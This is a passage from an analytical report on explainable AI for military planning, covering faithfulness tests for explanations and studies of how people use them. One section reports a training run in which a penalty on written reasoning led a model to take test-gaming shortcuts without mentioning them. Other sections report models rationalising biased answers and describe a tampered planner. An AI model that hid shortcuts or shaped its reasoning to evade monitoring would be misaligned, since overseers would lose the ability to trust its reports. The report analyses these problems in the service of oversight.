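
The requirement for readable planners therefore becomes harder to justify as planners improve. A department could reasonably impose it today and drop it later, provided the department tests how often plans are flawed.

The 47% threshold also rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that every replacement plan is sound. If one in ten is flawed and nobody checks it, the threshold rises to 53%. The second is that a staff without explanations catches no flawed plans. If officers would have caught and replaced 20% of the flawed plans anyway, by reading them or playing the enemy against them, the requirement is worthwhile only if explanations raise that share to 68%.

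On the other hand, the calculation counts every failure as equally bad. If a fatally flawed plan does three times as much harm as an ordinary failure, the original threshold falls from 47% to 13%. Experiments on people, described later, give some idea of how many mistakes staffs might catch.

### Less time to read

An explanation produced after the plan does not directly lower a sound plan's 80% chance of success, so catching any flawed plans would be a gain if reviewing the explanation took no time. But the enemy may move while the staff reads. If each hour of delay lowers a sound plan's chance of success by two points, a two-hour review reduces it from 80% to 76%, and the staff must again catch 47% of the flawed plans to break even. A half-hour review reduces it only to 79%, and the staff must catch 11%.

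Shortening the review also reduces the number of problems the staff can catch. The review should end when the benefit of another minute of reading no longer exceeds the harm from the delay. A staff could estimate the best length by varying the time allowed in exercises.

Readable plans may be worth most when time is short. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, further rounds of the game made contractors faster and more accurate at judging the prover's honest solutions within the 45-second limit. Given a whole day, a staff might understand a badly written plan that it could not understand in ten minutes. But if the staff has no time to read the plan at all, readability does nothing to make up for a planner's worse performance.

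### Plans that no officer would devise

A rule that people must accept each plan could reduce performance most if planning systems start to find better plans than any officer would devise. The size of the loss depends largely on whether officers can check such a plan once they see it. An engineer might not have thought of reversing the current through a transformer hours before the evening peak, but could follow the reason after hearing it. For plans like this, the rule adds only the time needed to explain them.

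Some plans may be too complicated to check even with an explanation. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, training worked when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced provers that were weak and hard to follow. The researchers suspect that checking may become impossible when the verifier is too far behind, though they could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. The ratio cannot be applied to a human officer, but the same problem could arise if planning systems become much more capable than the people who check their plans.

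Suppose a planning system forecasts a 90% chance of success for a plan that nobody on the staff can understand, while the best plan they can understand has a 76% chance. If the forecast is right, rejecting the strange plan lowers the chance of success by 14 points. But a plan can also look strange because it relies on a mistake in the simulator, and then it will fail in the field. If every strange plan is either as good as its forecast or certain to fail, the staff should accept one only when more than 0.76/0.90, or about 84%, of strange plans are as good as forecast. Officers can estimate that share by running strange plans from past exercises through a simulator built by different people. Until they have tested many plans this way, they have little reason to prefer the strange plan.

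## Whether an explanation given afterwards can be faithful

A defense department that accepts slower planning or weaker plans in return for explanations will want the explanations to be true, but DARPA did not clearly ask for that. In its 2016 call for proposals, it invited techniques for "inferring approximate models solely for the purpose of explanation". Some of these techniques might use abduction to "rationalize" plausible accounts. At the briefing for bidders the next day, DARPA described an explanation as something that "justifies" a recommendation, decision or action. None of the measures it proposed there directly tested whether the explanation was true of the system.

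This is hard to reconcile with the program's aim of appropriate trust, which a convincing but false explanation can undermine. The closest the program came to testing whether an explanation was true was asking users to predict what the system would do next. Someone who believes a false explanation should eventually predict wrongly, but only if the evaluator happens to choose a case where the system behaves differently from what the explanation implies, such as the light truck at noon.

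On a more charitable reading, DARPA was inviting methods that produce hypotheses about a system. Abduction means inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence, as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms, and such an inference can be correct. The hypotheses then need testing, and researchers have developed several ways to do it.

### Testing whether an explanation is true

The simplest test applies to surrogate models and measures how often the surrogate agrees with the original. If f(x) is what the original system does in situation x, and g(x) is what the surrogate predicts, their agreement over n test situations is

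A = (1/n) × Σ [g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

where the bracket counts as 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't.

A surrogate can score high on agreement with the policy and still be seriously wrong. Suppose a truck's journey consists of 20 decisions. In 19 of them the policy keeps the truck on the road, and the only real choice is which route to take at a junction. A surrogate that gets every routine decision right and the junction always wrong has an agreement of 19/20, or 95%. Testers can weight each decision by how serious a mistake would be. If a mistake adds 1 minute on the open road and 81 minutes at the junction, the surrogate's weighted score is 19/(19 + 81), or 19%.

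Randomly scattered errors matter too, because a plan is a chain of decisions. If the surrogate agrees with the policy on 95% of decisions and its errors are independent, it matches the policy throughout a 20-decision journey only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and throughout a 100-decision plan less than 1% of the time. The agreement score also depends on which situations the testers pick. The surrogate in the original truck example agreed with the policy on everything in the logs, but would have scored 50% on a test with all four combinations of weight and hour.

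A stricter test is to change the fact that the explanation cites, keep everything else the same and run the system again. If the decision stays the same, the explanation is in doubt, although a second reason may have been enough to produce the same decision. Testers should also change facts that the explanation leaves out. If changing one of them changes the decision, the explanation omitted a reason. Some explanations are easy to test this way. In an example that Charles River Analytics gives from its CAMEL software, the explanation is that an agent would have retreated if a particular enemy's health had been 50% higher, which anyone with the simulator can check. An explanation such as "the agent sensed weakness" can't be tested this way because it doesn't identify a specific fact to change.

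In a campaign, it is hard to change one fact alone. If testers move an enemy brigade 50 kilometers north, they also change which roads it threatens and how long its supplies take to arrive. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, use the term "fat-hand" for an intervention that alters more than the tester intended. A change can also create a situation unlike anything in the system's training, and the system's response may then be poor evidence of how it made the original decision.

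Finally, testers can replace the numbers that a neural network learned in training with random ones and generate the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the network learned. The test cannot show that an explanation is right, because one that changes along with the network may still be wrong. A staff could adapt the test to a planner whose rationales come from a separate language model, by giving the language model a randomly chosen route and asking why the planner chose it. If the rationale is as fluent and confident as usual, it is probably based more on the order and the terrain than on the planner.

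### Saliency maps that ignored the network

Researchers have applied the randomizing test mostly to saliency maps, the colored overlays that DARPA's toolkit specializes in. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized trained image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output. The maps made by two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, did not change however much of the network was randomized.

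The reason seems to be that these methods mostly trace outlines. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks the boundaries between shapes without a network or training data. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for identifying a bird, so someone looking at one map would have little reason to suspect that it had nothing to do with the classifier.

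Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of the network, but the signs in the map, which separate the pixels that counted for "bird" from those that counted against it, no longer matched the originals. A person comparing the pictures by eye could easily miss the change in signs. GradCAM passed, and so did the plain gradient method, which computes how much the score for "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly.

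In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape no longer had any relation to its label. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to shuffling the diagnoses on a set of CT scans. If the explanations stay the same after the shuffle, they did not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

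*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes these tests, reporting that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, so that a good map would look different from an outline. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures as well as the plain version did. The paper notes that researchers generally don't know what the correct map would be. Developers still use the original test, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where the maps changed a good deal after randomization.

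The method of covering part of an image and measuring how the classifier responds is less likely to fail this test, since it starts from the classifier's own behavior. All these experiments used images, but the warning against judging an explanation by its looks also applies to planning. A commander would find a map with the enemy's headquarters highlighted as reasonable as the outline of a bird in a photograph, whether or not it reflected how the system chose its plan.

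### Moving the tunnel

Game-playing agents are closer to planners, because their decisions form a sequence that an observer might call a strategy. Atrey and colleagues, whose work the US Air Force supported, first reviewed how other researchers used saliency maps to explain such agents. In 11 papers they found 46 claims based on the maps, only 3 of which had any further experimental evidence. Some claims were untestable, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

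The researchers then tested three claims of their own by altering the games. One was that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map highlights the area around it. If the claim were right, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. The highlight instead weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent was responding to something that depended on position on the screen.

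In Amidar, the game in which Charles River's agent turned out to have memorized its moves, the score on the screen was often as prominent in the saliency map as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few moments, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's results to different degrees, typically because it died early, but the saliency map hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not how it mattered or that a change in the display would be fatal.

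The third claim, that the agent watched enemies more closely as they approached, was the researchers' own impression from looking at the saliency maps. Over 1,000 frames of play, they found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its prominence on the maps, and moving the enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but unreliable for confirming them. The results show how easily people who know the field can see a strategy that isn't there, though not how often such explanations fail, because the tests covered one type of agent in two games. Officers trained to look for an opponent's intentions might be especially prone to this mistake.

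### Why better scores for each fact don't settle it

Many explanation methods produce a number for each fact instead of a picture. Two of the most common, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the case at hand with a baseline, such as an average of past cases, and divide the difference in the system's output among the facts. The numbers always add up to the whole difference:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

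Here φⱼ is the share that the method gives to fact j, and E[f(X)] is the average output over the baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that these shares can be no better than guesswork at predicting what the system would do if a fact changed.

For example, two policies each give the bridge road a score that depends only on the truck's weight, and send the truck over the bridge if the score is above 0.5. The truck weighs 19 tons, and the baseline is a 10-ton truck.

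| | Score at 10 tons | Score at 19 tons | Score at 21 tons | Share given to weight at 19 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

The share is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for both. This correctly suggests that weight doesn't matter under A, but it is misleading for B, where another two tons of ammunition would send the truck down the forest track.

Suppose an officer who sees a share of 0 declares "weight matters" with probability h. The officer will be right about B with probability h and about A with probability 1 − h. These add up to 1, as they would if the officer decided by flipping a fair coin. Skill in reading the number can't help, because the number is the same for A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, pairs like this exist for any neural network design of reasonable complexity. Two policies can also receive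 different numbers and respond identically to a change.

The proof concerns guarantees for every model of a given kind, so the numbers may still be informative about a particular system. It doesn't apply to simple linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. But the researchers also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. People use these methods for serious questions. One team studying clinical trials read a share near zero as evidence that an entry requirement for patients had no effect on the result.

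Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to test the system directly. To find out whether two more tons would change the route, a user can set the weight to 21 and run the policy. Johnson's Debrief and CAMEL both work this way. This method is the best argument that an explanation produced afterwards can be faithful, because the explanation reports what the original system did when someone changed its inputs.

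This takes a long time for large plans. One tool in the Air Force's experiments needed about 8 seconds for a set of options. If a plan depends on 300 facts and each run takes 8 seconds, changing each fact once would take 40 minutes, and changing each of the 44,850 pairs of facts would take just over four days. A staff would therefore have to choose which combinations to try, and could miss the one that mattered.

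### Plans found inside a network

All of these methods study the network from the outside or look at its input. Researchers have also looked for a plan inside a network. If a network has one, an explanation could be based on that plan instead of a guess.

The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player has to think ahead because boxes cannot be pulled, and pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no description of what its moves would do and no procedure for searching through them.

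The researchers worked in three stages:

1. They trained probes, small models that try to read a particular concept from the network's internal numbers. In Sokoban, such a concept might be where the agent will push a box next.
2. They followed how these concepts developed inside the network as it prepared to move, and saw plans forming.
3. They altered the internal plan and checked whether the agent's behavior changed accordingly. It did.

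This is evidence of faithfulness because of the last stage. A probe can find information that a network contains but never uses, and changing the information shows whether it has any effect. Bush and colleagues also found that the plans emerged in training at the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute, as one would expect if it was using the time to plan. The procedure the agent learned resembled a search that works forward from the starting position and backward from the goal at once.

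So a learned policy can have more reasons behind its actions than the agent that played Amidar. Well before the truck reaches the junction, it might be possible to read from its network a plan to take the forest track, and to tell an officer so. Networks differ in whether they contain such a plan, so somebody has to examine each one, and a high score in exercises won't show whether the plan is there.

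It is hard to identify correctly what a policy's internal numbers represent. In the truck policy's training, heavy trucks always left by day, so a probe meant to detect weight could actually be detecting the time of day. If researchers then altered that number, the route would change, and they would wrongly conclude that the policy had chosen the route based on weight. To avoid this mistake, they would have to test the probe on light trucks by day or heavy trucks at night, which requires them to already suspect the problem.

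A military campaign also has features that Sokoban lacks, most importantly an opponent and information that may be false. And a commander who could read the plan inside a network would learn what the system intended to do, and perhaps which alternatives it considered, but not necessarily why it chose one over the others.

### What written reasoning leaves out

When a language model writes out its reasoning before its plan, that reasoning is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, but it may still omit what most influenced the plan.

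*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) starts from studies in which researchers put an obvious bias into a question and the models' reasoning often failed to mention it. A military staff might introduce such a bias by accident, for example by mentioning in an order that the general prefers the bridge road. A model may then recommend the bridge and write a page about gradients and visibility without mentioning the general's preference.

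Conmy tested whether this also happens with ordinary questions by asking models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and supported each answer with a coherent-looking argument. They seem to have leaned towards one answer from the start and found reasons to suit it, though Conmy calls the evidence for this preliminary. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% in one commercial model. It was much lower in models trained to reason at length, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models date from early 2025, and the rates may differ for current ones.

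A low rate on this test is weak evidence that a model's explanations are faithful, because the test catches only contradictions. A model that always chose the bridge, however the officer worded the question, would pass every time. The test is easy to run, though, and a staff could use it on planning software by asking in separate sessions whether the ford is safer than the bridge and whether the bridge is safer than the ford.

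Conmy describes another fault that would matter more for plans. On hard math problems, models sometimes guessed an answer and then used subtly illogical steps to make it look rigorously proven. Forecasts of what an enemy will do are often guesses too, and a commander would be better off knowing that a forecast is a guess than reading a derivation of it.

One check is to alter the reasoning while the model is writing it and see whether the answer changes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models were mostly robust to such changes. The text may have had little to do with the answer, or the model may have detected and corrected the altered passage. The changes did significantly affect how efficiently the models reasoned, which suggests that they were not simply ignoring the text. If military staff edit a planner's reasoning and get the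 same plan back, they therefore cannot conclude that the reasoning played no part in producing it.

According to METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, researchers at Google DeepMind found that written reasoning is more faithful when the model cannot do the task without it. This is moderately good news for military planning. A model can choose between two roads without written reasoning, but it probably cannot schedule forty convoys that way, so what it writes about the schedule deserves more trust than what it writes about the choice of road.

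Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science "far from settled", and the models may change before it is settled. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the step-by-step reasoning of most current models. If a planning system does more of its work without producing text, the text it does produce will explain less of its plan.

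### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

How developers treat written reasoning can also make it less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as rewriting a test so that a faulty program passes it.

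Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the run was small and contributed to no production model. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone monitoring the text would have thought the penalty was working. But the features that mark a solution as a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

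These figures allow a rough estimate of what happened to the numbers. If shortcuts increased in step with their telltale features, then for every 100 at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. The penalty on the text was probably the cause, because talk of shortcuts stayed about constant in a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the scorer. A model can avoid a penalty for discussing shortcuts either by not taking them or by not discussing them. Training rewarded both equally, and the second was apparently easier to learn. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

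This mistake would matter even if only some developers made it, because some models can already shape their reasoning when instructed to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at controlling what appeared in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist.

### Institutions that reward a good story

A headquarters could repeat Google's accident without training anything itself. Suppose a commander sends back every plan whose rationale includes an acknowledged guess about the enemy, and the vendor uses the commander's approvals to improve the software. The software will stop acknowledging guesses in its rationales, but its plans will still depend on them, because every plan requires assumptions about the enemy. The commander will then read confident rationales for plans that are no better founded than before.

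People also adjust their explanations to please their audience. A staff officer who notices that the general dislikes the word "probably" will stop using it. But the officer still knows the honest answer, and the general can ask for it in private. After enough training, the software may contain no representation of the uncertainty it leaves out, so asking again would only produce another explanation in the approved style.

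If vendors must supply explanations that officers find clear and convincing, they have a reason to train for those qualities. Those qualities are also the easiest to measure, and DARPA's first measures are the user's ratings of clarity and usefulness. A department could instead score plans and explanations separately, judging plans by how they do in exercises and explanations by whether the decision changes when the cited facts change. It could also ask vendors to disclose whether any part of training had scored the written reasoning. The 2020 ethical principles already call for auditable methods, so this request would not be a new kind of demand.

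Vendors might also train their planners to pass that test. It is harder to fake, because the cited facts must influence the plan, but a planner could still pass by citing only facts that obviously decide it. For example, "We are going to the outpost because the outpost needs supplies" would pass without telling anyone anything useful. Testers would also have to change the facts left out of the explanation, and count it as a failure if changing one of them changes the plan.

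### Explaining a plan and justifying it

DARPA's word "justifies" blurs a distinction that much of this argument depends on. Strictly speaking, an explanation reports how the planner arrived at its plan, while a justification gives reasons to believe that the plan will work. Someone can check a mathematical proof without knowing how its author found it, and some plans can be checked the same way.

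In the truck example, the surrogate's rule about weight was false as an explanation of the policy, but it is a good justification for sending the 25-ton truck down the forest track, and an officer can confirm the bridge's load limit with the engineers. A rationalization may therefore be what a commander needs to approve a plan, provided that somebody checks it and nobody mistakes it for an account of how the machine works.

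A staff could check a justification of the supply column's plan line by line without access to the planning software, even if no officer could follow how the software found the plan. A complete justification also helps a unit adapt when events change, because it lists the facts on which the plan depends. A commander could later cite the justification to a superior without claiming to know how the software works.

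However, this check leaves a good deal out, most importantly the next plan. A sound argument for today's route is not evidence that tomorrow's will work, especially if the trucks are heavier or leave after dark. The staff has to check each plan afresh. If it skips the check because the last fifty plans were fine, it is relying on the planner again and needs to know how the planner works or how often it fails.

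A justification also shows only that a plan is good enough, not that it is the best available. The planner may have discarded a faster route for a bad reason. The staff will not learn this from an argument for the slower route, though it can ask about the faster one if an officer happens to think of it.

An explanation written afterwards can also mislead by omission. Software that justifies a plan it has already chosen may, like a lawyer arguing for a client, say only true things but leave out a report of mines at the ford because it does not help the case. A red team, or a second program assigned to argue against the plan, is more likely to find the omission.

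Plans that are each sound can also add up to something nobody would approve. Suppose an enemy has tampered with a planner so that, whenever two routes are equally good, it picks the one that passes a certain village. Each plan would pass inspection, because the chosen route is as good as the other. From the plans alone, reviewers could detect the pattern only by comparing them. If the planner were choosing between equal routes at random, the chance of it taking the village road ten times out of ten would be 1 in 1,024. A faithful explanation of any one of those plans would have revealed the tampering.

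The last gap concerns forecasts about the enemy. When the justification rests on one, such as "the enemy will hold its reserve in the north until Thursday", the commander again needs to know how the planner arrived at it. If the forecast came from recent sightings, it deserves some weight. If the planner only extrapolated from how enemies behaved in its training exercises, the commander should probably ignore it. Checking the rest of the plan would not show which source the forecast came from.

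## Whether explanations help people judge a machine's decisions

A faithful explanation is useful to a commander only if it leads to a better decision. Researchers call it correct use when a staff accepts a planner's sound plan, and correct rejection when it turns down a flawed one. An explanation that only makes people more likely to accept any plan raises correct use but lowers correct rejection, and that drop may not show in the overall score.

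For example, suppose a planner proposes 100 plans, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed:

| | Sound plans accepted | Flawed plans rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 64 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 76 |
| Persuasive but empty explanations | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

With the empty explanations, the staff makes more correct decisions but also sends out 16 flawed plans instead of 8. Few experiments on explanations of behavior over time report both rates. Many instead measure whether people can describe or predict what a machine does, which matters to a commander only indirectly.

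### Predicting a tank's next attack

Oregon State University's team in the XAI program ran a series of experiments on agents that play strategy games. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, describe one with 124 participants who had never taken a course in AI. The agent controlled a tank surrounded by four objects, and each turn it had to attack one of them. It had learned to predict six kinds of future reward separately, such as the points for destroying an enemy fort or the penalty for damaging a friendly one. It then added them up:

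Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here Q_c is the reward of type c that the agent expects from attack a in situation s. The agent chooses the attack with the highest total, Q. Suppose it expects 120 points from destroying a large fort but a penalty of 50 for later harm to its own side, and 60 points and a penalty of 10 from attacking a small fort. The totals are 70 and 50, so it attacks the large fort.

The researchers drew each Q_c as a bar, so that people could see which gains outweighed which losses. The bars are faithful because the agent chooses by adding up those numbers. The researchers also made saliency maps by altering one property of an object, such as its health, and recording how much the predictions changed. Each participant predicted 14 of the agent's decisions. After each one, one group saw the bars, one saw the maps, one saw both and one saw neither. Participants then described how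 the agent worked.

Only the participants who had both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who had none. The bars and maps drew attention to different things. The agent had sometimes attacked at random while it was learning, so it still predicted that it would hit its own side far more often than it did. All eight participants who noticed this flaw had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent changed its behavior when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps.

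The explanations helped much less with predicting the agent's choices. No group's predictions improved during the session. When the agent made a choice that seemed odd, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group beat the 25% expected from random guessing. On three decisions, participants with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. People with both explanations tried to take everything into account and ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

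This result is discouraging because a commander would ask for an explanation mostly when a plan looks odd. However, participants predicted each decision before they saw its explanation. The experiment therefore tested whether they had learned enough from earlier explanations to predict the next decision, whereas a commander can read the explanation of the plan at hand.

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, suspected that the agent was part of the problem, because it had no model of how the game would unfold and so gave people nothing coherent to learn. They built a planning agent, which predicts what will follow from its own moves and the enemy's, and compared it with an agent that does not. In a study with 22 participants, the 11 who saw the planning agent made 48 statements about its reasoning that drew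 on the explanations, while the other 11 made 20. The planning agent's group also reported 9 flaws, and the other group reported 4. This is mildly encouraging for military planners that search ahead, but the groups were small and the researchers counted how often people used the explanations, not how often they were right.

### An after-action review for AI

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s. After an exercise, a facilitator takes the unit through what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and what to do differently. Oregon State's team adapted the procedure for people assessing an AI's decisions.

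Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested AAR/AI on 65 people who had played strategy games but had never studied AI. Participants watched a replay of a StarCraft II game in which two AIs bought troops that marched towards each other along two lanes. The replay stopped twice, and participants looked for faults in the losing AI's reasoning. They could see part of its search: five of the 20 moves it had considered, the reply it predicted to each, the situation it predicted would follow, and its estimated chance of winning. The display contained ten known faults. In one, the AI predicted that the enemy would have two new soldiers of a certain type in the next round, although the enemy's only building for producing them could make just one per round.

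All the participants saw the same explanations. As they worked, 33 of them had to answer the review's questions about what the AI had done, why, and what they would change. The other 32 could search however they liked.

| Average per participant | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 18% | 12% |

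People who used the review did better on all ten faults. They took significantly longer, but did not report a significantly heavier workload.

Both groups had explanations, so the experiment shows the value of the review procedure but not how much the explanations added. Participants without the review found, on average, only 8% of the faults, even though they knew the game, had a faithful view of the AI's search and knew that the AI was going to lose. In the earlier example of a readable planner whose sound plans succeed slightly less often, the staff had to catch 47% of flawed plans for the requirement to be worthwhile. Even with the review, participants found only half that share of faults.

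The two percentages measure slightly different things, because a flawed plan may contain several faults and the staff has to find only one to send it back. If a plan contains three faults and an officer has an independent 23% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.77³, or 54%. With an 8% chance of finding each, it falls to 22%. But even with the review, more than four out of five reports were false alarms, which a staff would also have to investigate.

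The researchers had also made the task easier by exaggerating faults that people in trial runs had hardly ever found, and by limiting the display to a part of the search that contained all ten faults. A commander reviewing a campaign plan would not have this help. But participants had only two hours, which the researchers think was too short to complete the task. The procedure would be easy for a headquarters to adopt, since officers already know it and can ask most of its questions about a plan before carrying it out.

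### Choosing between two drones

PARC's project in the XAI program came closer to comparing courses of action. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes COGLE, a system in which simulated drones deliver supplies to units in the mountains. For each mission, the user decides which of two AI-controlled drones would do better. The explanations compare what each drone did, give reasons based on experiments that established what each was good at, and mark the risks on a map.

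In the user study, people saw the explanations after making their choice. The explanations were meant to teach them to pick the better drone by themselves, but had only a small effect. Stefik and colleagues later concluded that explanations would probably help more if people saw them before deciding, because missions like these combine too many factors for people to draw general lessons easily.

They suggested that conclusion but had not tested it. It is plausible for military planning, where a rule learned from one operation ("this planner is good in mountains") may fail in the next because the weather, the enemy or the load has changed. If it is right, officers cannot rely on past explanations to judge when to trust a planner, and they need the reasons for each new plan in time to use them.

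### Choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles

The US Army Research Laboratory has tested explanations that people see before they decide. In the experiment that Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, report, participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. The researchers varied how much it displayed:

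- At the lowest level, participants saw the plans themselves.
- At the middle level, they also saw the agent's reasons for recommending them.
- At the highest level, they also saw the outcomes it projected and how uncertain it was.

Each participant did eight missions at each level. In three of the eight, the backup plan was right because the agent had not taken something into account, such as the commander's intent or fresh intelligence. Anyone who always took the recommended plan would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time.

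When the agent showed more information, participants were better at both accepting its correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones, so they were not simply agreeing with it more often. Their workload and response times did not increase. This is the most relevant success in the research for a military staff, because participants were choosing between machine-made plans and some of the recommendations were wrong.

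The display of the agent's reasons helped because participants had the commander's intent and the intelligence reports in front of them, so they could check the reasons against these and see what the agent had missed. If the agent had been wrong about something none of them knew, they would have had nothing to check its reasons against.

Later experiments have not settled how much software should show its users. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) also found in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* that showing more helped performance, usability and trust, but that displaying uncertainty might reduce usability and trust. DST Group, Australia's defense research organization, reviewed this work and judged that the results were not clear-cut. In one experiment, trust rose only when the agent displayed its uncertainty. In another, trust rose when the agent gave its reasons, and also displaying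 its uncertainty made no difference.

However, a fall in trust may be useful to the staff. If a planner reports only 60% confidence in its forecast, an officer who trusts it less as a result has understood it correctly. Trust ratings cannot distinguish that officer from one who found the display confusing. Armed forces have a good reason to collect rates of correct use and correct rejection, because these can distinguish the two.

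The laboratory's research on convoys shows that a little more information can undo the benefit of an explanation. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe simulations in which an operator supervised a robotic ground vehicle, a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats on all sides. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes when something unexpected happened. Short written reasons made operators less likely to accept bad suggestions. Superfluous details made the situation more ambiguous, and operators performed worse and went back to accepting suggestions without checking them. In a second experiment, where operators started with more information about their surroundings, seeing the agent's reasons made little difference to this complacency.

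### Correcting an out-of-date map

Chakraborti and colleagues also tested model reconciliation on people in a mock rescue operation. A robot inside a damaged building had information about which corridors were blocked by rubble. Twenty-seven participants played the commander outside, who had only the old map. On each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's route was the best available or merely workable, and they could ask for an explanation in the form of corrections to their map.

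Participants gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. If a participant has a chance p of being right, the expected score without an explanation is 50p − 20(1 − p), or 70p − 20. Requesting an explanation therefore raises the expected score only if it raises p by more than 5/70, about 7 percentage points, so participants had some reason not to ask for one out of habit.

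A large majority of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. When the explanation left out the facts needed to prove that the route was the best, they mostly recognized that it showed only that the route would work. When the robot chose an explicable route, meaning one that was already the best on the participant's own map, people asked for explanations much less often, but still about a third of the time.

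The study also put figures on the choice between explaining a plan and making it more familiar:

| Robot's route | Average cost of the route | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the robot's map | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Best on the human's map | 16 | 0 |

Explaining two or three facts allowed the robot to use routes about three times as efficient as the familiar ones. The averages come from different mixes of maps, so the exact ratio means little, but they suggest that a robot can be much more efficient if it explains an unfamiliar route than if it keeps to a familiar one.

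In a companion experiment, 22 people wrote such explanations themselves. Most included every difference between the two maps, but when the researchers asked them to be brief, most gave only the minimum. Some added notes on why other routes were worse, which suggests that corrections alone did not always seem enough.

An important limitation of the test is that the robot's map was always right. All of its routes were workable, so participants lost nothing by believing every correction, and most strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The experiment shows that people can understand corrections and draw the right conclusion from them, but not whether they would notice a false one. It also had no comparison group that judged the same routes without explanations.

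### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Some plans may look odd because they rely on a strategy that people have never used. Chess offers a little evidence that experts can learn such strategies from a machine. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and researchers at Google DeepMind searched its network for concepts that influenced its moves but seldom appeared in human games. They kept only the concepts that another AI could learn from examples, reasoning that people might be able to learn them too.

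Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried a new set of positions, and all four did better. The solutions consisted only of moves and continuations, with no written rule describing what the positions had in common.

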